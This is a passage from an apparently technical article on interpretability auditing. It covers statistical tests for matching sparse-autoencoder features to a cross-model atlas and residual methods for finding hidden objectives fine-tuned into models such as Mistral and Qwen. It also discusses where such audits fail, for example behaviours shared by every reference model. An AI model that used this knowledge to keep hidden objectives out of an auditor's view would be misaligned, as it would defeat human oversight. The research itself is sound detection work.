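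Like the softmax shares in the knitting example, these probabilities sum to 1 whatever $x$ is. Suppose two types are equally common, with $f_1(x)=10^{-9}$ and $f_2(x)=10^{-12}$, and typical members of either type have values near 1. The item fits both types very badly, but type 1 gets a probability of 0.999 and Chow's rule accepts that label. The probability would be the same if both values were a million times larger. High confidence therefore shows only that one label fits better than the others.

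Several common classifiers, including the plain logistic regression tested in *Leveraging the Cell Ontology to classify unseen cell types*, give any unseen cell type a probability of exactly zero. Adding a rejection cut-off helps only sometimes. In *A comparison of automatic cell identification methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, some classifiers trained on mouse pancreas cells labelled mouse brain cells as insulin-producing beta cells, even though they had a reject option.

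Michielsen, Reinders and Mahfouz (2021), in *Hierarchical progressive learning of cell identities in single-cell data*, compared two classifiers. A linear support vector machine learns boundaries between cell types, while a one-class version learns a boundary around each type from that type's own cells, so a cell can fall outside every boundary. When they removed one of six simulated cell types from the training data, the linear version left 38.9 percent of that type's cells unlabeled, and the one-class version left all of them unlabeled.

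However, when no type was missing, the one-class version refused 4.8 percent of the simulated cells, compared with 0.9 percent for the linear version. On mouse brain data it never correctly labelled a type with only 11 cells, and when Michielsen and colleagues removed a whole branch of related types, the linear version was better at refusing cells of those types.

An auditor could add a "none of these" option to the formula above, but this requires a value of $f$ for unknown features, which means assuming what they look like. The auditor could instead test the match itself.

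### Two tests that limit different errors

A statistical test compares a score with its null distribution, the spread of scores expected if a stated hypothesis were true. Two opposite tests are useful for a feature's best match: a chance test, which assumes that the feature is unrelated to the atlas, and a quality test, which assumes that it has a true match there.

| Test | Starting hypothesis | Effect of rejecting it | Error the test limits |
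|---|---|---|---|
| Chance test | The feature is unrelated to every entry | The feature may keep its label | False labels on unrelated features |
| Quality test | The feature has a true match | The feature loses its label | False novelty |

Each test limits only how often it rejects its own hypothesis when that hypothesis is true. A feature that passes the quality test at the 5 percent level may still have a false label. How often this happens depends on the test's power, the share of absent features it detects, and is not capped at 5 percent.

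Running both tests is more informative than running either alone. If a match beats chance but is worse than true matches usually are, the feature probably resembles an entry without being the same thing. If a match is no better than chance but still within the normal range for true matches, the measurement is too weak to support a decision, and the auditor needs more text on which the feature is active.

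### Testing whether the best match beats chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, built a null distribution for the similarity of two models by shuffling. They keep one model's representations in order and shuffle the other's, so that each input is paired with a random one. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. Adapted to a single feature and an atlas, the procedure would be:

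1. Record how active the feature and every atlas entry are on each comparison text.
2. Correlate the feature with every entry and keep the highest value, $s_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Shuffle the feature's values among the texts, correlate it with every entry again, and keep the new highest value.
4. Repeat step 3 $K$ times, giving the chance scores $s^{(1)},\dots,s^{(K)}$.

The p-value, the probability of a score at least this high by chance, is then

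$$p=\frac{1+\#\{k: s^{(k)}\ge s_{\text{obs}}\}}{K+1}$$

The added 1 counts the original order as one of the possible orders, so $p$ is never zero. With 200 shuffles, the number Gröger and colleagues used in their simulations, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/201, or about 0.005.

Step 3 has to repeat the whole search, because the best of many chance scores is much higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues studied this in comparisons that report the most similar pair of layers. If the chance scores have mean $\mu$ and their upper tail is no heavier than a normal distribution's with spread $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ comparisons satisfies

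$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\max}]\le\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for a constant $C$. In simulations with unrelated random data, the maximum rose as the models grew from 2 layers to 128. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum did not solve the problem, but calibrating the maximum did.

An atlas search involves far more comparisons than a search over layers. The cosine similarity between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/48, or about 0.021. Among 65,536 random directions, the best match to a given direction is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above 0, a cosine of about 0.09. This estimate assumes the directions are spread evenly. Real features cluster, so the chance level for a real atlas may be higher.

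The knitting feature's similarity of 0.31 to "chess notation" is far above 0.09, so the label would easily pass this chance test. It should pass, because knitting patterns do resemble chess notation. The test removes labels whose similarity to the feature could be due to chance, but it doesn't catch the most believable false labels, which come from related concepts.

The chance level also depends on how often a feature is active. Suppose a feature and 65,536 atlas entries are each active on 3 of 30,000 tokens, independently at random. About 20 of the entries will share one token with the feature, and each of these will have a correlation of about 0.33 with it. If the feature and entries were each active on half of the tokens, the highest chance correlation would be only about 0.025. A single cut-off of 0.2 would therefore accept meaningless matches for rare features and could reject weak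 but real ones for common features.

Shuffling single tokens can also make chance matches look significant, because neighbouring tokens share a topic. Two unrelated features that are both active throughout one long document would correlate more strongly than they would after the tokens were shuffled. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped samples need shuffles that preserve the grouping. For an atlas, this means swapping whole documents or long passages of equal length.

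Lan and colleagues tested for chance similarity differently, by comparing correlated pairs of SAE features with random pairs. Nearly all pairs of layers after the first layer had p-values of at most 0.01 on one of their two measures. This tests a whole set of features at once, so it can show that two layers have features in common but not which ones.

Calibration also weakens some of the evidence for building atlases. Gröger and colleagues re-examined 204 pairs of vision and language models that earlier work had used to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. After calibration, the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both models.

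*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used the same calibration and found that models also agree on a network of links that spans the whole dataset, though they agree less when the distances must match as well. Neither study compared two language models, so the findings apply to atlases only indirectly. They suggest that comparing two features by their most strongly activating texts may work better than comparing exact activation strengths.

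### Testing whether a match is as good as a true match

The quality test needs a sample of features whose true atlas matches the auditor already knows, called calibration features. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how to turn such a sample into a test. The auditor scores the best match of each of the $n$ calibration features, scores the new feature in the same way, and computes

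$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores at least as poor}}{n+1}$$

Suppose 11 of 999 calibration features have a best similarity of 0.31 or lower. The knitting feature's p-value is then 12/1,000, or 0.012, so a test at the 5 percent level would withhold its label.

The calculation doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. If the new feature has a true match and is otherwise like the calibration features, all 1,000 features are equally likely to occupy any place in the ranking, so the new one has a 5 percent chance of being among the 50 with the poorest scores. The calculation assumes only this property, called exchangeability, which covers everything that could affect the score, including the map, the texts and how often the features are active.

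The 5 percent is an average over all the calibration samples the auditor might have drawn, so the real false novelty rate for any one sample may be higher. With 99 calibration features, about one auditor in twenty would have a rate above 9 percent. With 999, the rate would usually be between 4 and 6 percent. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of auditors, such as 90 percent, but these detect fewer outliers.

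### A conformal method for labelling cells

López-De-Castro, García-Galindo and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal inference for reliable single cell RNA-seq annotation*, built this test into a program that labels cells. It works in two stages:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses each cell's profile and reconstructs it, learns from one part of the reference. The program compares each query cell's reconstruction error with the errors of the calibration cells, which it has set aside. If the resulting p-value is too low, the cell stays unassigned.
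2. For each remaining cell, the program computes a p-value for every known type and returns all the types that it cannot reject. At a 5 percent error level, this set should contain the true type at least 95 percent of the time.

The second stage can't handle an unseen type on its own, because no set of known labels contains the right answer. It may return an empty set, which amounts to a refusal, but it may also return one wrong label. So the program has to remove unseen types before this stage.

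López-De-Castro and colleagues tested the program in ten experiments on lung, pancreas, breast and mouse embryo data, each time removing cell types from the reference but leaving them in the query. For lung tissue, the reference held immune cells from healthy donors. On healthy lungs, the share of known cells that the program wrongly flagged stayed within the chosen limit. On lung tumours it exceeded the limit, because the disease had changed the known cell types too. In both cases, the program detected most of the cells whose types had been removed from the reference.

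Even on healthy lungs, many flags were false when the removed type was rare. Naive B cells made up 1.54 percent of that query, so at the 5 percent level, a detector that caught all of them would still flag about three known cells for each naive B cell.

The second stage also depends on how well the first detects unseen cells. In the pancreas experiments, which left out six cell types, the program missed many of the unseen cells when the cut-off was strict, and the label sets contained the true type less often than the stated rate. Raising the cut-off closed this gap in all but one experiment, where it remained even after the program had detected most of the unseen cells. This suggests that some known cells also differed from the reference.

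### Ten thousand features at once

An atlas search is likely to have the same imbalance, with few missing items and many known ones. Suppose the new model has 10,000 features and the atlas lacks 300 of them. An auditor runs the quality test on each feature at the 5 percent level, with 70 percent power.

| | Flagged as missing | Keeps its label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the atlas | 210 | 90 | 300 |
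| Present in the atlas | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 695 | 9,305 | 10,000 |

Although each test has an error rate of 5 percent, 485 of the 695 flags (70 percent) are false. The 90 false labels are harder to notice because they make up only 1 percent of the remaining labels.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false flags among all flags. To hold it to 10 percent for 10,000 features, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

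$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{10{,}000}\times0.10=\frac{k}{100{,}000}$$

The auditor then flags the $k$ features with the smallest p-values. The more features have very small p-values, the more lenient the limit becomes.

But with 999 calibration features, no p-value can be smaller than 0.001. To flag anything, the auditor needs at least 100 features with a p-value of 0.001, or at least 200 with 0.002 or less, and so on in the same proportion. The procedure therefore flags either no features or at least 100. If the atlas lacked only 40 concepts, the procedure would probably flag none of them, even if each matched worse than every calibration feature.

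For the 300 absent features, the outcome depends on how far their scores lie from those of true matches. Suppose that both sets of scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, far enough apart to give 70 percent power at the 5 percent level. The approximate results are then:

| Rule | Absent features flagged | Present features flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature at 5 percent | 210 | 485 |
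| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10 percent, 999 calibration features | Usually 0 | Usually 0 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10 percent, 9,999 calibration features | 30 | 3 |

With 999 calibration features, an average of only about 60 features would have the smallest p-value, well short of 100. Ten times as many calibration features would produce a short, mostly correct list that would still omit nine in ten of the features absent from the atlas.

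The right list depends on its purpose. Someone publishing a list of new concepts should control the false discovery rate. An auditor looking for a hidden objective may do better to read all 695 features, because 30 percent of them are really absent from the atlas, compared with 3 percent of the whole dictionary. At 10 minutes each, reading them would take 116 hours, which is possible, and a language model could do much of the first reading.

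Testing fewer features also helps. If the auditor tests only the 1,000 features most active in suspicious conversations, 10 features at the smallest p-value are enough for a discovery. The auditor has to select the features without looking at their match scores, and choose calibration features in a comparable way.

These p-values all depend on the same calibration sample, so they rise and fall together. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this dependence as the main difficulty in controlling false discoveries. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average over calibration samples.

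Fisher's test combines many p-values to check whether the new model has any concept that the atlas lacks. If there were ten times as many tested features as calibration features, the test's error rate would rise from the intended 5 percent to about 31 percent, according to the large-sample formula of Bates and colleagues.

### Where the calibration features come from

Calibration features can come from a held-out reference model, which can also serve as a control for the map. The auditor has to use evidence other than the match score to decide which of that model's features have true matches, such as the judgments of people who read both features' passages without seeing the scores. If the auditor counted only pairs with a similarity above 0.7 as true matches, every new feature below 0.7 would get the smallest possible p-value, and the test would become a fixed cut-off again.

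It would take less work to train a second SAE on a model already in the panel and use all of its features for calibration. The starting hypothesis would then be that the new feature is an ordinary feature of a model the atlas covers. But SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds share only some of their features, which limits how well any atlas can match a new SAE's features. The calibration sample would therefore contain many poor matches, and a feature would have to match exceptionally badly to be flagged. Calibrating only on confirmed matches gives the test more power, but the test then also flags features that look new only because of the seed.

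Neither source guarantees that the calibration features resemble the new model's. Corbetta, Finos and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints*, distinguish two ways in which a reference and a query can differ. Under covariate shift, the measurements themselves have changed, as they do with batch effects. Under label shift, each cell type looks the same but the mix of types is different. They assume that other software has already removed the batch effects, and correct the mix as follows:

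1. They split the query cells into two random halves.
2. They use a classifier to estimate how common each type is in one half.
3. They resample the calibration cells to match that mix, then calibrate the labels for the other half.
4. They swap the halves and repeat.

This requires a reliable classifier. It also assumes that every query cell belongs to a known type, so it can adjust for a shortage of B cells but not for a type the reference lacks.

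For language-model features, a similar correction could use firing frequency, the share of tokens on which a feature is active. The auditor can measure this without a classifier. Rare features tend to match less well, so a new dictionary with more of them will produce more false novelty. The invented figures below show the effect of a cut-off that refuses 5 percent of the calibration features.

| | True matches below the cut-off | Share of calibration features | Share of new features |
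|---|---|---|---|
| Common features | 2% | 80% | 40% |
| Rare features | 17% | 20% | 60% |
| Overall false novelty | | 5% | 11% |

The auditor could resample the calibration features to match the new dictionary's mix, which would bring the overall false-flag rate back to 5 percent. But rare features would still produce most of the false flags. To limit the rate for both rare and common features, the auditor would have to compare each feature only with calibration features of the same kind.

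López-De-Castro and colleagues used the closest published method, but to assign labels rather than to detect unseen types. They calibrated each cell type separately, which protects rare types but becomes unstable when a type has few cells. As a compromise, they pooled types with similar calibration scores. Grouping features by frequency involves the same trade-off. If the auditor divides about 1,000 calibration features into five equal groups, the smallest possible p-value rises to about 0.005, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10 percent could not flag any features unless it flagged about 500 at once.

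A histogram of the p-values is a partial check on the calibration. The p-values of features with true matches should be spread evenly from 0 to 1, apart from random variation. In the 10,000-feature example, about 485 of these features would fall in each interval of width 0.05, and the absent features would add 210 to the lowest. López-De-Castro and colleagues saw a roughly even spread for healthy lungs and a heavy excess of low values for tumours. A sharp peak near 0 above a flat background is consistent with missing concepts, while a gradual slope across the whole range suggests that the calibration features don't resemble the new ones.

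The flat part can also help estimate how many concepts are missing, without identifying them. Few absent features will have a p-value above 0.5, so doubling the number above 0.5 estimates how many features have a true match. In the example, this gives about 9,700 matched features and leaves about 300 absent. But with only 999 calibration features, the estimate has a standard error of about 320, so it could not distinguish 300 missing concepts from none.

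### Retreating to a broader label

Refusing to label a feature discards information if the feature clearly belongs to a broad category. Theunissen and colleagues tested a partial refusal, in which the program moves up a tree of cell types until the probability is high enough. The probability of a broad type is the sum of the probabilities of the types within it, so a cell with a 45 percent chance of being one kind of T cell and a 40 percent chance of being another has an 85 percent chance of being a T cell. Partial refusal left far fewer cells without any label than complete refusal did.

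Corbetta and colleagues add an error guarantee. They use calibration cells to choose how much probability a broad type must contain to include the true type at least, say, 95 percent of the time. A type can have two parents in the official catalogue of cell types, and a slightly different threshold can lead to a different parent. Enterocytes, for example, are both intestinal epithelial cells and columnar epithelial cells. To keep the guarantee despite this, the program also includes the branches it would have chosen at lower thresholds, so it may have to return all epithelial cells.

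An atlas could group its entries into a similar tree. This would suit cases of different grain. For example, if a feature represents one knitting stitch and the atlas has entries for several others, the auditor could label it simply "knitting". But atlas entries have no official catalogue, and a tree that people find sensible may not fit the data. Theunissen and colleagues found that classifiers using a tree lost accuracy on two fruit-fly datasets, probably because the official anatomy terms did not match the patterns of gene activity.

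Switching to a broader label does not detect missing concepts, because the probabilities still cover only known types. They always sum to 1 at the top of the tree, so the program can always find a label that is broad enough. The label for the hidden Lunaria Mousse advertisement might change from "desserts" to "food", which is true but even less likely to attract attention. The auditor should therefore run the quality test first. If a feature fails it, a broader label can still describe what the feature resembles, provided the record also marks the feature as having no match in the atlas.

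## Searching what the atlas cannot reconstruct

Matching features one by one requires a full dictionary of the new model's features. Wu and Che avoid this by subtracting the atlas's reconstruction from the new model's activations and learning features only from the residual. They describe these features as outside the reference panel "by construction". In their experiments the residual contained features for planted objectives, but a residual also contains much that the panel already has.

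### From the panel to the residual

The atlas starts with joint training. Researchers run $k$ reference models on the same text. At each aligned token, a single encoder $E_A$ takes in the activations of all $k$ models and computes one sparse code, and a separate decoder $D_i$ for each model turns that code back into the model's own activation:

$$\mathbf{z}_A=E_A(\mathbf{h}_1,\dots,\mathbf{h}_k),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}_i=D_i\,\mathbf{z}_A$$

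Training minimises the sum of the $k$ models' FVUs. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) had already trained one dictionary on three vision models in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. They computed each code from one randomly chosen model, whereas Wu and Che compute each code from the whole panel.

The researchers then freeze the atlas and use ridge regression to fit a decoder $D_\star$ from its code to the new model's activations $\mathbf{h}_\star$. The residual is

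$$\mathbf{r}_\star=\mathbf{h}_\star-D_\star\,\mathbf{z}_A$$

Finally, they train a second, smaller SAE on these residuals:

$$\mathbf{z}_B=E_B(\mathbf{r}_\star),\qquad \text{minimise}\quad \text{FVU}(\mathbf{r}_\star,\,D_B\,\mathbf{z}_B)$$

This second SAE treats the residuals as fixed data, so training it changes neither the atlas nor $D_\star$. Its features start without labels.

### Leaving one model out

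Wu and Che used instruction-tuned versions of five models and trained two atlases, each with 65,536 entries, on 150 million tokens of web text. They left Mistral out of Atlas A and Qwen out of Atlas B, so each atlas has one model to attach as new. The table lists the FVU for every model.

| Model | Atlas A | Atlas B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.38 | 0.38 |
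| Mistral 7B | 0.59 (held out) | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.73 (held out) |

They also replaced each model's activations with the atlas's reconstruction and measured how much its next-token predictions changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions stay the same. The divergence was between 0.17 and 0.44 for panel members and 0.43 for held-out Mistral. For held-out Qwen it was 1.25, about seven times the 0.18 measured when Qwen was in Atlas A's panel.

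Wu and Che argue that this gap measures how much of Qwen lies outside the panel, because an atlas fits the same activations much better when Qwen is a member. But Mistral's FVU rose by 0.24 when they left it out, slightly more than Qwen's rise of 0.20. A rise of about 0.2 may therefore be what usually happens when any model is left out, and Qwen stands out only in the effect on predictions.

Leaving a model out of the panel would raise its FVU even if it had no concept of its own. A panel member's activations go into the encoder, its features shape the dictionary, and its decoder trains together with the rest of the atlas, whereas a held-out model gets only a linear decoder fitted afterwards.

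### Two FVUs for the same model

Wu and Che also report an FVU of 0.117 for held-out Mistral, after planting an objective in the model and fitting a new decoder on neutral text. A small planted objective can hardly account for the fivefold drop from 0.59, and they do not explain it.

The two figures probably average the errors differently. Wu and Che call the values in their main table "per-dimension FVU", which suggests that they computed an FVU for each coordinate of the activation vector and then averaged them. The standard formula adds up the squared errors of all coordinates before dividing. Their training curve supports this explanation, because the FVUs of Atlas A's four panel members add up to 0.60 at the end of training but 1.64 in the table.

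The two averages can be far apart if one coordinate is much larger than the others. Suppose 1,000 ordinary coordinates each have a variance of 1, of which the atlas misses 59 percent. One huge coordinate has a variance of 4,000, of which the atlas misses 1 percent. The average of the separate FVUs is 0.59, but the pooled FVU is

$$\frac{1{,}000\times0.59+4{,}000\times0.01}{1{,}000+4{,}000}=0.126$$

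Many language models have such coordinates, called massive activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the middle layers of ten models and found that a single direction held 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance. If that direction has a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}\approx(1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

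For Qwen2.5 7B, their SAEs left 0.04 percent of the total variance unexplained, but 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. They did not test Mistral, so this explanation of the 0.117 is an inference. Still, an auditor should not take 0.117 as proof that the atlas captures 88 percent of what Mistral represents.

Massive activations may also explain part of Qwen's large KL divergence. They steer attention towards certain tokens, and Wu and Che found them the hardest part to reconstruct, especially in Qwen. If a decoder working from other models' codes puts them on the wrong tokens, the predictions could get much worse even though no concept is missing.

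To check this, an auditor could remove the dominant direction before fitting the decoder and report the FVU for the rest. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction when training SAEs and added it back afterwards. Jiralerspong and Bricken dealt with a similar problem in Qwen3 by ignoring any activation whose norm was more than twice the median in its training batch.

### Three planted objectives

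To test the method where they knew the answer, Wu and Che fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen on three hidden objectives. One was to promote Lunaria Mousse, another was to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles (an ancient theory of planetary motion), and the last was to advocate belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody deity. For each fine-tuned model, they took these steps:

1. They fitted a decoder on neutral text.
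2. They collected answers to prompts that brought out the objective and to matched control prompts that did not.
3. They trained a residual SAE with 4,096 features on both sets of transcripts.
4. They ranked its features by how much more active they were on the objective's transcripts than on the controls.

A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three per model, although six runs are a small sample. On the Mistral versions, Wu and Che compared the method with an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model alone and with a crosscoder trained on that model and Llama. The last column below shows how many times more active the top six features were on the objective's transcripts than on the controls.

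| Method | Training data for each new model | Mean rank of the best relevant feature | Median activity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas and residual SAE | 52,622 tokens and 360 transcripts | 1 | 8.5 |
| SAE on the model alone | 400 million tokens | 12 | 9.7 |
| Crosscoder | 400 million tokens | 9 | 10.7 |

Wu and Che attribute the better rank to the subtraction, which removes ordinary vocabulary and chat phrases that would otherwise compete with the planted objective for places in the dictionary. But the dictionaries also learned from different texts. In the Lunaria run on Mistral, 59 percent of the residual SAE's 17,056 training tokens came from transcripts that displayed the objective. The other two methods needed 400 million tokens, presumably of general text in which a fictional dessert almost never occurs. Training an ordinary SAE on the same transcripts, without subtracting the atlas,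 would show how much the subtraction contributes.

The residual SAE also had only about four training tokens per feature, so it could come close to memorising them. Its FVU of about 0.06 is therefore weak evidence that it would work on new text. Its top features had the lowest median ratio of the three methods, so they did not separate the two sets of transcripts any better than the other methods' features did.

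The ranking also depends on Wu and Che's choice to compare transcripts that displayed the objective with transcripts that did not. An auditor who could assemble those two sets would already know about the brand. The experiment therefore measures how well someone who suspects an objective can retrieve its feature, not how often an uninformed search would discover one.

It is also uncertain whether the top feature represents an objective. The passages that activate it most strongly in the Lunaria audit include "signature mousse cakes" and "Consider Lunaria Mousse". Any model that reads those transcripts, including the original Mistral, has to represent these words. The brand is fictional, so an atlas learned from web text would have no entry for it, whether the feature represents an objective or only the words. Running the original Mistral on the same transcripts would show whether the feature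 comes from the text or from the fine-tuning, but Wu and Che do not report this control.

They did test the features' effect on behaviour by subtracting a weighted mix of the six top-ranked directions while the model wrote its answers. The share of answers displaying the objective fell from 100 percent to 59 percent at a strength of 14, 5 percent at 15 and zero at 16. Subtracting the directions only while the model read the prompt had no effect.

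This links the directions to the output, but removing the direction for a brand's name would suppress the name regardless of what caused the model to write it. The control answers never displayed the objective before or after steering, so we cannot tell from them whether steering damaged the answers in other ways. Wu and Che acknowledge that steering can make answers generic.

Planted objectives are probably also easier to find than tendencies a model acquires in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics. In many cases, the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the first five tokens of random web pages revealed the topic. With this information, an AI agent identified the broad objective more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.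 Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace.

When the original model is available, this comparison is also simpler than using an atlas and does not require transcripts that display the objective. The atlas is more useful when no earlier version of the model is available.

### What else the residual contains

A residual feature is part of what one fitted decoder failed to reconstruct. That much is true by construction, but it does not follow that the panel lacks the feature. Let $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{raw}}$ be the best linear prediction of the new model's activation from the panel's raw activations, and $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{code}}$ the best linear prediction from the atlas code. The residual then splits into three parts:

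$$\mathbf{r}_\star=(\mathbf{h}_\star-\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{raw}})+(\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{raw}}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{code}})+(\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{code}}-D_\star\mathbf{z}_A)$$

| Part | Likely contents |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{h}_\star-\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{raw}}$ | Concepts the panel lacks, nonlinear structure, misaligned tokens, and known concepts in unusual places |
| $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{raw}}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{code}}$ | Concepts the panel has but the atlas's dictionary lacks |
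| $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{code}}-D_\star\mathbf{z}_A$ | Errors in the fitted decoder |

The FVUs of models in the panel show how large the residual's other contents can be. Atlas A leaves 53 percent of Qwen's variance unexplained even with Qwen in the panel, so none of that variance can come from outside the panel. When Qwen is held out, the unexplained share is 73 percent. Roughly, then, nearly three quarters of the held-out residual would remain even if Qwen were in the panel.

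**Gaps in the dictionary.** In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the reconstruction error of a model's own first SAE, so no new model was involved. For a Qwen model, adding 1,024 features from the second SAE raised the explained variance from 57 to 72 percent on chemistry texts and from 46 to 73 percent on Russian texts. The model had already represented this material, but its first SAE, trained on educational web pages, had missed part of it.

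*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports a similar pattern for medical text. The residuals of general-purpose SAEs contained more linearly predictable structure than those of SAEs trained on clinical text, which suggests that the general-purpose SAEs had left out features they could have learned. A joint atlas may also lack an entry for a concept that only Llama has, even though Llama is in the panel, because an entry that helps to reconstruct four models reduces the training loss more than one that helps a single model.

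**Nonlinear structure.** Engels and Smith split SAE residuals into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew, so a larger atlas might not remove it. They also trained a new SAE on each part. Features from the nonlinear part were only about 5 percentage points less interpretable than those from the linear part, even though the nonlinear part seems to contain few undiscovered features. An interpretable feature found in the residual is therefore weak evidence that the atlas lacks a concept.

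**Errors in the fitted decoder.** Ognev and colleagues explained about 66 percent of the variance of the held-out Gemma 3 with a decoder alone. When Gemma was included in training from the start, the code of any one of the other three models explained 78 or 79 percent. Those models' activations must therefore contain information about Gemma that the frozen atlas and its decoder did not capture. The comparison somewhat favors joint training, because Gemma was used to help select the active entries and the calculation used the length of Gemma's own code.

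**Misaligned tokens.** If the alignment pairs the wrong tokens, the code describes different text from what the new model has just read. Jiralerspong and Bricken recorded outright failures in 17 of 2,000 samples. Of these, 14 were chats, mostly with unusual quotation marks, symbols or emoji. Auditors often search chats for hidden behaviour, so they should check that a residual feature is not active only where the alignment fails.

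The residual can contain concepts that the atlas already has, because an atlas entry is active only where the reference models detect its concept. Suppose a user mentions a birthday and the new model already represents desserts, but the reference models do not. The dessert entry is inactive, so the new model's dessert direction goes into the residual. An auditor can detect this by comparing the residual feature's direction with the directions in $D_\star$. A close match means that the atlas is not missing the concept, though the concept's early appearance may be what the auditor is looking for.

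### Comparing with a panel member

A residual feature becomes evidence of a missing concept only if the panel's own residuals lack it. The most direct check is to repeat the procedure on a model that cannot have anything outside the panel:

1. Attach a panel member with the same kind of decoder, fitted on the same neutral text.
2. Run it on the same transcripts as the new model and compute its residual.
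3. Train a residual SAE of the same size on the same number of tokens.
4. Set aside every feature of the new model that has a counterpart in the panel member's residual SAE.

This would add little work to Wu and Che's experiments. They already fitted new decoders for all five models on each atlas to compare how strongly the models use each entry, but trained residual SAEs only for the held-out models.

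A panel member is an imperfect control, because its activations help produce the code. Its residual will usually be smaller than a new model's, so some errors in the new model's decoder will still look like new concepts. Training another atlas without the control model would remove this advantage but would take much more compute.

In step 4, many residual features would also lack a counterpart by chance alone, because SAEs trained separately with different random seeds share only some of their features. An auditor could avoid training the second SAE by predicting each residual feature directly from the panel members' residuals, much as the earlier test predicts a feature from raw activations. The values below are invented.

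| Feature in the new model's residual | $R^2$ from the panel's residuals | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Active on polite closing phrases | 0.75 | The atlas's dictionary has a gap |
| Active on the words "Lunaria Mousse" | 0.70 | Any model represents these words when it reads them |
| Active just before the model mentions the brand | 0.05 | Only the new model may have it |

The comparison separates a feature that responds to text about the brand from one that might be involved in promoting it. Like the earlier test, it can miss nonlinear representations, and its cut-offs must be set using known cases.

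### Political framing in Qwen

Wu and Che also searched for differences that nobody had planted. They trained a residual SAE with 8,192 features for each held-out model, this time on neutral web text. They then ranked the features by how much more active they were on 96 political transcripts than on 96 neutral transcripts about institutions.

In Qwen, the top features concerned emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, election irregularities, and arguments that put law and order above individual rights. The top-ranked atlas entries covered the same general political topics for both models, so the difference was in the residual.

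To test whether these features affect behaviour, Wu and Che subtracted a mix of the top six while Qwen answered two sets of 20 prompts, giving 50 answers to each prompt. In one set, the share of political questions that Qwen refused fell from 100 to 64 percent. In the other, the share of answers framed around law and order fell from 100 to 42 percent. The subtraction had almost no effect on 100 prompts about mathematics, code, recipes and weather.

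These results suggest that the features influence how Qwen writes about politics, but they are much weaker evidence that the other models lack these features. Mistral's residual also contained political features, on topics such as denying permits for protests and treating surveillance as a defence against terrorism. Comparing political with neutral transcripts tends to bring political features to the top of any model's residual, whether or not the panel has them.

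Wu and Che call the finding "panel-relative" because Western developers trained all four models in the panel, and a panel with closer relatives of Qwen might absorb the same features. They scored the answers with an automated rubric and had no ground truth to compare the result with. They found no political prompts on which Qwen started from a neutral position, so they could not test whether steering leaves neutral political answers unchanged. They published only aggregate results, partly to protect researchers, which makes the finding harder to check.

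A different method gives some support. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder on a Llama model and Qwen3 8B, a later model in the Qwen family, and found a feature for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives that only Qwen appeared to have. But Qwen3 8B is a different model, and the features are not the same.

Atlas A allows a more direct test, which Wu and Che do not report. Its panel includes Qwen, yet Qwen still leaves a large residual. If the same political features appear in that residual too, being in the residual is no evidence that the other models lack them. If they appear only in the Atlas B residual, the case for a real difference is stronger.

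### What the whole panel shares

A search of the residual will miss a concept that every reference model has and uses in the same places as the new model. If every model in the panel flatters its users, for example, the atlas will probably have entries for flattery and will reconstruct the new model's flattery. Wu and Che point out that such behaviour becomes normal by the panel's standard.

This is not strictly a failure of the search, because the atlas contains the concept. But an auditor checking whether a model is safe also has to read the atlas entries the model uses. Those entries can affect the model's behaviour even when the atlas fits it badly. When Wu and Che added the directions of ten entries linked to refusal, the share of harmful requests refused rose from 28 to 58 percent for Mistral and from 74 to 98 percent for Qwen. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

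The choice of panel therefore determines what can count as new. Wu and Che suggest it could consist of models that have already passed a safety review, so that anything in the residual would be a priority for inspection. However, any problem the review had missed in all of those models would become part of the atlas.

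## Training one dictionary on two models to find features only one has

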